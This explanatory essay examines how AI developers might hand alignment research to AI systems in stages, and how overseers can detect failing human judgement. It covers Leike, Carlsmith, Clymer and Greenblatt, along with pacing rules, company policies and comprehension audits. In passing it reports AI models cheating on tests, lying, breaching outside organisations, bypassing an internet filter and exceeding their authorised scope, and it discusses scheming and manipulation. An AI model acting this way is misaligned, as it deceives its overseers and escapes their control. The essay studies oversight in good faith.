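Later plans shortened the part of the chain that people have to supervise. In 2023, OpenAI announced a team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with four years to work out how to align superintelligent AI. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. The team later collapsed, but Leike pursues a similar idea at Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he doesn't think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. He thinks it is much easier to build a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves.

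People would then have to take only one short step themselves, since the new researcher would be about as capable as its overseers. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, Leike argues that alignment, though unsolved, looks increasingly solvable. He had been optimistic since 2022, but he admits it wasn't obvious that alignment would survive the growth of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. Some early models with a lot of this training were worrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied.

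Leike believes that newer models are better aligned. In reply to readers, he cited automated audits, fixed tests, studies of models' internal workings, and the experience of millions of users. He added that researchers who try to create misaligned models for study have to work hard to succeed, and that they could then remove the misalignment with more training on human feedback. Most of this evidence can't rule out scheming, although studies of internal workings could help to detect it.

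One reader objected that AI researchers built from the same model would make the same subtle mistakes, with nobody independent to correct them. Leike agreed this was a worry, but expected a period in which AI did more and more of the research while people still judged the important results. He thought most small judgement calls in research don't matter much, but named the models' performance on tasks without clear answers as one of the plan's biggest weaknesses.

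Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks where existing tests can measure the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that automated researchers outperformed 28 experienced people at reducing measurable faults such as deception and flattery. It also warns that an AI's errors could pass unnoticed in research that people find hard to judge.

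In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agrees with Leike that most current models are fairly well aligned, but he doesn't share Leike's confidence and remains very worried about later ones. Leike says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved". When a reader asked about progress beyond the human level, Leike said that the way to get there wasn't very clear yet and that the automated researcher would have to work it out.

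## Can decisions be handed to AI in stages?

Leike hopes an automated researcher will continue beyond the human level. That would require people to stop checking its work at some point, but they could stop for one kind of decision at a time. A health department might use an AI system's forecasts of hospital admissions without review, while its committee still examines the drugs the system recommends and decides how much extra weight to give severe illness. This is partial deferral, in which people stop checking some of the decisions AI systems make. Under full deferral, AI systems decide nearly everything, including how to build and test their own successors.

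In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes between checking an AI's work and maintaining control, meaning safeguards that would hold even if the AI turned against the developer. Full deferral gives up both, but a developer can give them up at different times. For example, it might accept an AI's research strategy unread while still limiting which computers the AI can reach. Control makes mistakes easier to reverse, but it doesn't improve the strategy.

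### An order for handing over research

Carlsmith describes three kinds of research, which suggest where to begin. Work that tries to raise or lower a clear number can go first. If an AI system proposes a way to make models cheat less often on programming tests, its overseers can measure the rate before and after. Normal science comes next. Reviewers must judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits other results, but a wrong explanation usually leads to a prediction that fails. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research here, such as experiments on whether auditors can find an objective hidden in a model. He thinks alignment researchers have better experimental tools than neuroscientists, because they can look inside a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed.

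Conceptual work would come near the end. It includes overall strategies, arguments about which dangers to expect, and part of any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of reaching agreement on such questions. Value-laden choices, which facts alone can't settle, belong at the very end.

This order is based on how well people can check the work, which may have little to do with how well AI does it, so an AI system might be ready for value-laden work long before anyone could tell. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research in this sense, because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. In 2025 he already found leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

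Mistakes are also more serious in the later stages. If flattery or cheating spoils research meant to make models more capable, the training run fails and the company tries again. If it spoils a safety case, Carlsmith notes, the company might not get a second attempt.

He hopes that automating the kinds of work that can be checked will make the rest easier to check. If AI systems can already run experiments as well as the best human researchers, they could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight itself. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to rediscover them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps. Or they could train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and check its work at difficulty 2,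 as evidence of how it will behave at difficulty 3, where nobody can check its work.

Carlsmith denies that this is circular, since people could also build an AI that does physics without doing much physics first. But each experiment relies on an answer that isn't available for the real question. Whoever planted the mistakes had to be able to recognise them, and the step from difficulty 2 to difficulty 3 is safe only if nothing changes abruptly in between. Carlsmith also suggests simulating a small society to test whether overseers can judge policies with AI help. The simulation could show how many people a budget would leave without hospice care, but the committee would still have to decide how bad that was.

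### The "alignment MVP" and the people who check it

Carlsmith wants to use this route to reach what Leike called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a safe automated researcher at least as good at alignment as top human experts. Building an alignment MVP is no harder for people than aligning a superintelligence unaided, and they might manage it even if they couldn't align a superintelligence themselves. Carlsmith acknowledges that the MVP could still fail to solve alignment, either because no amount of research at the top human level is enough or because there isn't time to do enough of it.

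Once people have an alignment MVP, they could in principle keep supervising AI systems, even ones much better at research than they are. They wouldn't have to approve each step. The research could continue while people read the results and stepped in only when they found a problem.

That arrangement depends on the readers keeping up. Josh Clymer, a researcher who has proposed several ways of passing safety work to AI, imagines AI agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. If checking a task took a tenth as long as doing it, a company would need 500 people checking full-time, eight hours a day. In Clymer's view, a company that can no longer keep up has already passed the work to AI, even if someone still formally approves each release.

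People who keep the conceptual work for themselves will also slow down the whole project. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go ten times faster. If AI did 70%, it would go about 3.3 times faster, however capable the AI became. A company in a hurry would be tempted to hand the remaining 30% to AI as well.

### Comparing AI with the people it would replace

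Clymer judges the safety of deferral relative to the people the AI would replace, who also make mistakes, leak secrets and grow tired of alarms. The AI has to be more capable than they are at everything the task requires. It also has to be more trustworthy, which for Clymer means that it keeps behaving as safely as it did in tests.

The task can be large or small. A developer might ask an AI system to do all the remaining work of making superintelligence safe, or only to build and vet a more capable successor, which would then build and vet its own. The developer could also just ask the system whether to trust it with either job. This last option is less cautious than it sounds, because a scheming AI would recommend itself, and so would an honest one that overrated its own judgement.

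Clymer would combine several kinds of evidence to show that an AI is trustworthy. Tests could indicate that the AI isn't faking good behaviour. AI systems could monitor each other, so that one could misbehave only if others did so at about the same time. The developer could pay them for catching each other. Clymer treats this monitoring as a second layer of defence because similar systems may fail together.

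All of this assumes that people can train an AI to do good research they can't judge. Yudkowsky and another critic, John Wentworth, object that if people reward research that looks right to them, the AI will learn to repeat their mistakes. Clymer answers this objection in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025).

Clymer would reward an AI for good habits of inquiry, such as noticing what is uncertain and responding properly to evidence, rather than for agreeing with the person grading it. He compares graders to the sweepers in curling, who guide a moving stone but never place it on the target. To keep their opinions from affecting the grades, graders would assess work on questions such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, and avoid questions such as whether guns should be legal. The developer would then check whether the habits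 carry over to harder problems. For instance, it could exclude everything written after 2020 from an AI's training data and see whether the AI discovers what researchers found later.

This makes sense for questions of fact, where better habits should lead to answers that somebody can eventually confirm. It is less reassuring for choices that depend on values, because the questions Clymer would keep out of training are the ones on which people's values differ most. One reader of his post pointed out that the worrying kind of bad research is hard to distinguish from good work. The reader also expected AI systems to change their goals as they reflect, in stranger ways than people do when, say, a lawyer becomes a monk. Clymer replied that people have many of these failings too, and that institutions have often corrected them over time. But those corrections relied on people who could see that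 something had gone wrong.

### Greenblatt's plan for full deferral

Greenblatt wrote his plan for a developer with little time. He thinks full deferral in a rush carries huge risks, and he would much rather have more time. If a developer can't get that time, though, he expects full deferral to be the best strategy left. The plan also assumes that the developer has dealt with scheming separately, since a scheming AI could pass every test.

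Once people had deferred to AI systems, those systems would have to keep their successors aligned and decide when to make them more capable. They would also have to protect people from outside dangers, including rival AI projects and biological weapons, and gain time for this work, perhaps by coordinating with foreign rivals. They would always have to stay corrigible, which for Greenblatt means obeying an agreed group of people, being honest with them and not manipulating them. Much of this work lacks quick feedback, so the systems would need good judgement as well as good intentions.

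Greenblatt suggests that a reasonable target is for the AI's judgement to match that of top human safety researchers. He thinks the level of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares would probably be enough, although they disagree a great deal. He expects poor choices within this range to waste effort, perhaps slowing progress fivefold, but not to increase the danger greatly if the AI has a moderate amount of time.

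He would defer only to AI that is slightly more capable than the job requires. More capable AI is harder to oversee, more likely to scheme in his view, and harder to stop if it does. Extra speed would also save little time, because AI at the level of human experts might already run more than 30 times faster than they do. Suppose people need four months to prepare a safe hand-over, and the AI then does work that would take people 40 months. At 20 times human speed, the AI finishes in two months, for a total of six. At 500 times, it finishes in under three days, for a total of just over four months. If people needed two extra months to make the faster AI safe, the developer would save no time.

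Greenblatt hopes the AI will improve both itself and its successors, so that it doesn't have to be perfect at the start. He calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". An AI inside the basin is aligned, wise and competent enough to make the next generation better in all these respects.

Whether AI judgement improves or worsens over generations could depend on small differences in the first system. Suppose a system has x serious flaws in its judgement, and its successor has x²/10, because a more flawed system is worse at finding flaws. If the first system has 9 flaws, the next five generations have 8.1, 6.6, 4.3, 1.9 and 0.3. If it has 11, they have 12.1, 14.6, 21.4, 46 and 211. The number of flaws shrinks from any start below 10 and grows from any start above it, so an overseer would have to tell 9 from 11 to know which would happen. Nobody has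 measured such a rule in real AI, but the example shows that the consequences of deferring to AI can change sharply at a threshold even if people's ability to evaluate it declines gradually.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, though he calls the situation unclear. He finds it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to enter.

Greenblatt tentatively puts the AI's chance of successfully managing the risks at ">90%?", given a good start and only a small or moderate lead over outside dangers, such as one month. This estimate doesn't include the chance of getting a good start. If that chance were 50%, this route would have only about a 45% chance of success. He also thinks a developer is unlikely to be justifiably very confident beforehand that deferral would go well.

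The month could also be too short. Staying in the basin takes research, and Greenblatt acknowledges that the effort required could be anywhere from negligible to ten times that of making AI more capable. If a new generation took one week of capability research, ten times as much safety work would take the same systems ten more weeks. He hopes that the effort needed will fall as AI labour becomes abundant, and that the AI could gain extra time along the way.

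### Which decisions would people keep?

Greenblatt wants people to keep the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. The AI would deal with urgent dangers and leave people's options open. However, the urgent work also requires many value judgements that people couldn't check in time. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that lobbies a government. Someone has to decide how persuasive it may be, and whether that limit should change if a rival AI that it believes is scheming is already using superhuman persuasion. The AI might also have to decide whether to do something morally dubious that would make an AI takeover much less likely.

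Even the rule that keeps people in charge needs interpretation. A corrigible AI must not manipulate people, but the ordinary idea of manipulation comes from dealings between people of roughly similar ability. An AI that could predict how each possible phrasing would affect a listener would need a more precise definition, and Greenblatt acknowledges that working one out could depend on values.

Suppose the health committee keeps the decision about severity and asks an AI system to lay out the choices. The system writes three accurate budgets and introduces them with the story of a child who would lose treatment if severe illness got more weight. The committee then votes freely. Whether the system informed the members or steered them depends partly on a value judgment, which the system made before they met by choosing how to introduce the budgets.

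Greenblatt hopes the AI would make an honest attempt at such questions and ask people where that helped. He accepts that it might settle some of them differently than people would have wanted. But he thinks interpreting a term like manipulation should be much easier than working out everything people would value after long reflection. This reply is reasonable for most mistakes, since people who remain in charge can correct them later. It is weaker for a mistake about manipulation, because people whom an AI has steered may see nothing to correct. If value is fragile, people could lose most of what they were trying to protect through one such mistake.

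People could decide every philosophically loaded question themselves, but then the AI would have to wait for their answers. A developer could instead build an AI that pursues good outcomes directly and doesn't remain open to correction. Greenblatt considers this second approach substantially worse by default because it adds difficulties and risks.

### The argument for handing over early

Greenblatt expects companies to put off deferring to AI for the bad reason that it sounds more frightening than training a more capable model. A company that keeps training while it delays will end up deferring to a system that is harder to check, with less time to check it.

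Suppose a rival is three months away from building a dangerous system, and the research needed to deal with the danger would take people 50 years. AI would have to do the research 200 times faster than people. If people needed a month to check each year's worth of research, the checking alone would take more than four years. Waiting for a larger model could make things worse. If training it took two of the three months, the AI would have to work 600 times faster than people in the remaining month, which might require an even larger model.

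But a company that hands decisions to AI early gives up the chance that something else will help in the meantime. For example, the rival might have a setback, or governments might intervene. Deferring to a scheming AI after one month is therefore worse than deferring to the same AI after six. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, involves a much longer wait, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

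It is also possible that any AI capable enough for deferral would already be very dangerous. Deferral might require AI that learns from limited experience as efficiently as top human experts. If so, that AI could far surpass them by training on much more experience than a person has in a lifetime. Greenblatt guesses that deferral doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident, and he says the possibility makes the plan substantially less attractive. It is also not certain that larger models are more likely to scheme, because if they learned from fewer examples, developers could choose and grade each one more carefully.

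The company may also ignore the AI's advice. Greenblatt imagines leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no takeover risk. If such leaders ordered a wise AI to proceed as fast as possible, they would lose some of the benefit of deferring to it.

### How much AI research AI already does

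Companies have made the most progress with work that is easy to check, such as reducing measurable faults, which Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did in the study by Chen and colleagues. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

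OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026).

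These are all companies' reports about their own systems, and none describes full deferral. The rise at Anthropic is steep, but the amount of work Claude leads doesn't measure how well its supervisors can judge that work. It would help to know how often they caught serious mistakes and how often they missed ones that turned up later. In the outside test by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI agents managed the engineering but not the conclusions, which fits the order that Carlsmith's categories suggest.

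Early success could also make people careless. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research to AI near the human level might seem fine at first and leave little margin for error if it suddenly failed. It proposes testing safety researchers with planted flaws, on the grounds that people who miss simple flaws are unlikely to catch harder ones. Its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form.

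### What early stages reveal about later ones

A good record at one stage is evidence about the next only if people's judgement fails in a similar way at both. The table applies the toy accuracy formula to three kinds of work, with midpoints at gaps of 9, 6 and 3 instead of the usual 5. The numbers are arbitrary, but their order reflects an assumption that people lose the ability to judge value-laden work first.

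| Kind of work | w = 2, gap of 2 | w = 2, gap of 4 | w = 0.2, gap of 2 | w = 0.2, gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | 99% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Normal science | 94% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Value-laden choices | 81% | 69% | 99.7% | 50.3% |

On the gradient picture (w = 2), the health committee's accuracy on scientific work falls from 94% to 87% as the gap widens. This decline is also a warning about value-laden choices, where the committee's accuracy starts lower and falls further. No single result would be a clear reason to stop, so the committee would have to decide in advance how many mistakes it could accept. On the threshold picture (w = 0.2), the two easier kinds of work look perfect throughout, while accuracy on value-laden choices drops to chance. A department that waited for problems with its forecasts or drug appraisals before worrying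 about severity would therefore act too late.

Greenblatt would look for such changes directly. He would ideally like a graph of how well AI behaves as tasks get longer and harder to check, for different amounts of supervision in training, though he expects real measurements to be messier. A developer could also run a long trial before deferring. An AI that works at 50 times human speed for five months does about 21 years of work, so a one-month trial would cover about four years of work. Checking that work is a bigger problem than the length of the trial, because in fields that depend on philosophical argument, it might take people many months or even years.

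A department can reverse a stage if it notices the mistake, still has people who can do the work, and can undo the decisions already made. Admissions forecasts meet these conditions as long as the department's forecasters keep their skills. Greenblatt would have the AI monitor how deferral was going and bring people back in if that seemed better than the alternatives. But he adds that once AI is better than people at making deferral go well, and nobody can slow down, letting it repair its own mistakes would work better than halting. People could still take the decisions back at that point, but this would make matters worse.

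A mistake in a severity weight may be hard to reverse, even though the weight takes up only one line in a budget. The mistake may never be noticed, and hospices that closed because of it may be difficult to reopen. If human judgement of value-laden choices fails abruptly, a longer record at the earlier stages can't make up for that. The department would have to limit the damage instead, for example by trying an AI-chosen weight in one district first.

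Leaving value-laden work until last has a drawback whether the limit to human evaluation is sharp or gradual. People hand this work over last because they are least able to check it, but by then the gap between what AI can do and what people can check is at its widest. It may be better to train and test AI on value-laden choices early, while people can still judge the results, even if people keep making the decisions for much longer. Greenblatt similarly wants developers to improve AI's philosophical skills and general wisdom before more dangerous abilities. He doubts that companies will do this unprompted, because they have little commercial incentive to improve AI at work where feedback is so poor.

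He also suggests that people could keep one task, such as strategy, until later AI systems were ready for it, and accept the slower pace. A health department could tolerate that pace for decades, but a developer with a rival one month behind might not be able to tolerate it at all.

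## How fast can development go if the limit's shape is unknown?

How long people can keep checking AI's work depends partly on how fast AI improves. If their ability to judge it fades, the decline must last longer than it takes them to detect it and respond (the pacing condition).

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the health department tests its committee every three months and needs two more months to act on a bad result, for instance by hiring outside reviewers and withdrawing AI-drafted plans. If the committee's accuracy starts to fall just after a test, five months pass before anything changes. Suppose also that accuracy falls steadily from 95% to 55%. The table shows what happens if the fall takes twelve months at today's speed of AI progress, if progress is twice as fast, and if the fall takes only two months.

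| Length of the decline | Time to spare | Accuracy when the department acts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7 months | 78% |
| 6 months (progress twice as fast) | 1 month | 62% |
| 2 months | None (the decline ended 3 months earlier) | 55% |

A department can meet the condition and still act late. In the second row, it has a month to spare, but its committee is already doing little better than guessing.

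The delay can also exceed five months, because a test has to show a clear fall in accuracy. If the twelve-month decline starts one month before a test, the committee's mistakes rise from about 10 in 200 to about 17, an increase that could easily be chance. The department would probably wait for the next test, and so act six months after the decline began.

Monthly testing alone would not let the department respond to the two-month decline in time, because it would still need two months to act. It would also have to decide in advance to stop using AI-drafted plans as soon as the committee failed a test. It could then stop within a month, with accuracy at about 75%.

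### How quickly companies reacted in 2026

Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of how quickly AI companies respond in practice. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). By 18 August, it had announced a two-week pause in some of the training for its latest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

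OpenAI reacted faster the next time. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that gave them access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

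The problem at Anthropic took longer to come to light. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

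These cases suggest that a company can act within days or weeks once it knows about a problem, which is faster than the two months in the example. But both companies paused in response to visible incidents, and in the July case the victim disclosed the attack first. Neither paused because it had measured a loss in people's ability to evaluate AI. Such a loss, as when a committee starts approving worse budgets, doesn't trigger computer alarms.

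OpenAI came closer to responding to a measurement when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Even so, the tests measured the AI's behaviour, not its overseers' skill. The length of a pause also matters, because a few weeks may be enough to repair a faulty filter but are unlikely to restore a skill that staff have lost.

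### Two rules and their costs

A department that doesn't know whether the limit is sharp or gradual still has to choose a rule. It could become more cautious as measured error rises. For example, it could have outside experts re-check a share of AI-drafted plans equal to twice the committee's error rate, which would be none of them if the committee was always right and all of them if it was guessing and wrong half the time.

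This suits a gradual decline. In the toy accuracy formula with w = 2, experts would re-check 18% of plans at a capability gap of 2, 38% at 4 and 62% at 6. With a sharp limit (w = 0.2), they would re-check under 1% at a gap of 4, even though the committee was about to fail. At a gap of 6 they would have to re-check nearly everything, but the department wouldn't know this until the next test. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* gives a formal rule of this kind. The rule tightens restrictions on an AI agent after each observed loss and relaxes them after safe actions, so it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

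Alternatively, the department could set a fixed stopping point with a safety margin. If it believed judgement failed at a gap of 5, it could refuse any system that took the gap above 4. This would work well with a sharp limit, because the committee would still be wrong only 0.3% of the time at a gap of 4. With a gradual decline, the committee would already be wrong about 19% of the time at that point, and the rule would have required no extra caution before then. The department would also give up systems for work that people could still judge, such as admissions forecasts.

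Keeping a margin can mean giving up a lot of useful capability if nobody knows where the limit is. If judgement might fail anywhere between a gap of 3 and a gap of 7, a cautious department would have to stop before 3. If the true limit was 7, it would give up more than four units of useful capability. If AI gained one unit a year, patients would miss more than four years of improvements.

A department could use both rules, re-checking more plans as errors rose and stopping at a fixed point even if no errors appeared. It would have to do the extra checks and forgo some useful AI. It would still need to limit the size of each upgrade, because a single jump from a gap of 1 to a gap of 9 would take it past any margin before it could run a test.

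### What Anthropic's policy measures

AI companies mostly publish fixed rules, with stopping points based on what AI can do rather than on how well people can judge it. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has thresholds for AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. Another threshold covers AI that could commit serious sabotage because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems.

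Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more closely related to the pacing condition. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, or if the company expects it to. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time people have to notice a decline, so the speed is worth watching, but a company that waited for the doubling before preparing would already have lost half that time.

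Anthropic used to require a sixfold buffer between its current models and a dangerous threshold. It measured the buffer in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently models use it. In an example in the current policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year at normal speed and 81-fold at double speed. At those rates, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months at normal speed. At double speed, it would last slightly less than the five months the health department needs.

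Anthropic dropped the sixfold requirement in October 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict how large a buffer it needed. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also explains that its latest tests had finished three days after a three-month deadline, and that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It considered the risk of going without numerical predictions minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but thought they might become necessary later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

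In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. To avoid relying on such judgements alone, it had already committed, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to writing sabotage risk reports for all later models clearly more capable than that one. The growing difficulty looks like a gradual decline in Anthropic's ability to assess AI, but the company did not quantify the decline or give a level at which it would stop.

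In its current policy, Anthropic also anticipates that AI might do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might manipulate the evidence. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence in that case, but the policy includes no test of whether the company's staff could meet them.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. A change just after one report's cut-off date might therefore not appear in a risk report for about seven months, which is longer than the whole decline in the second row of the table. The company can act sooner, and it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. But those 30 days begin only after somebody has recognised the greater risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*,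 an assessment by a research organisation, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

The policy commits Anthropic to delay development in only two cases. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risks were contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models can make strong safety cases, and Anthropic would wait until it matched them. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. But if a less careful rival were a month behind, the policy would not require Anthropic to wait for its staff's judgement to catch up.

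*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February rewrite, expects the move away from hard commitments to upset some readers but points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. A fixed stopping point protects people only if the company keeps it when stopping becomes expensive. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

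Anthropic sets measurable goals for other parts of its safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an internal method that gets past its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. The company announced in October that it had met this goal ahead of schedule. It could set a similar goal for how often its reviewers catch planted flaws in AI-written research.

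### Google, OpenAI and proposals to slow the frontier

Google DeepMind also bases its rules on capability. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets critical levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment, and the company adds alert thresholds as an early warning. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. This is reasonable if capabilities grow smoothly, but risky if a model can jump past both thresholds between tests. When a model reaches an alert threshold, a company safety council or similar body reviews and approves the response, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. The time taken for review and approval counts towards the response time in the pacing condition.

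OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. It therefore covers an AI that evades its overseers, but overseers can also fail because an AI's work is too difficult to judge, even when the AI isn't trying to evade them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, setting checkpoints based on AI capability, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. In November, he added principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". If the limit is sharp,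 people may see no sign of a problem before they lose the ability to detect one.

Bodkin and colleagues find that no existing proposal for pacing AI makes progress depend on evidence that people understand what they are building. These proposals include Amodei's checkpoints and a plan from the AI Futures Project, which would limit the computing power available for research on AI capabilities and impose a delay before a new model could do AI research. The delay would at least give people time for tests, whether the limit was sharp or gradual, but they would have to spend some of that time testing their own ability to evaluate AI.

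Governments could also require a safety case before a large training run, not only before release. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters. An earlier safety case would give people more time to respond, but it would protect them only if someone could tell whether its argument was sound.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined a published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Google DeepMind argued that, to do this, a model would need to be able to hide its actions as well as the most skilled people could and to understand its own situation. The company used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

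The claim about hiding relied on a comparison with employees. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so it should also stop an AI that is worse at hiding. Barrett and colleagues objected that Google DeepMind hadn't adequately described the oversight in practical terms. AI systems also work faster than employees and can produce more than people could realistically review, and many copies may make the same mistake at once. Reviewers may accept whatever the AI suggests when they are tired or hurried, and they may be manipulated by its output.

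The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires much skill at hiding. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, nobody had to deceive an overseer, because a single change got past ordinary checks and took effect before people could stop it.

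The review found that Google DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Barrett and colleagues wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it, since developers are trying to improve some of the abilities it assumes are missing. They were unsure whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and they considered its gaps typical of the field.

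The reviewers' own work shows how long outside scrutiny can take. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months and completed only one round of comments. If the health department needed such a review before acting, it would take eight months instead of five, and the six-month decline would already be over. A full-time team might be faster, but the reviewers left open how much faster a review could be.

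### How a comprehension audit works

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which would make progress depend directly on human understanding. Auditors would examine a "contribution", a meaningful piece of research for which someone is responsible, such as an experiment or a change in how a model is trained. A contribution might include the work of hundreds of AI agents, and the people who directed the work and accepted the results would have to answer for all of it.

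Outside auditors with technical expertise would first spend about two weeks learning how the company works. They would then follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases, and select contributions to audit. They would choose some at random, to get a fair picture, and others because they were important or showed signs of little human review. The auditors would study each contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody had time to cram.

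The meeting would last up to about ninety minutes and resemble a thesis defence. Contributors would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how it changed. They could use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They would have to disclose anything they had learned since completing the work, because the auditors want to know what people understood when they approved it. Nobody would need to know everything, but someone would have to be able to answer for each important part.

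Bodkin and colleagues set three tiers of understanding, because nobody can fully explain how modern AI models work.

| Understanding required | Parts of the contribution |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed |
| Good familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

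The team would pass, pass conditionally or fail. A conditional pass would come with a deadline for filling less serious gaps, while one critical gap could mean failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work, including internal use, until the team showed that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in place while the board decided. Individuals would face no punishment.

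In the health department, committee members might have to explain, without help from AI, why the budget gives severity the weight it does and which patients would lose treatment as a result. If none of them could, the budget would not take effect.

Since the company would agree to these consequences in advance, it would lose little time deciding how to respond. The time needed to detect a problem would depend on how many teams had stopped understanding their work. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues expect two auditors to manage about two audits a week, so 17 audits would take about nine weeks and 90 would take about 45.

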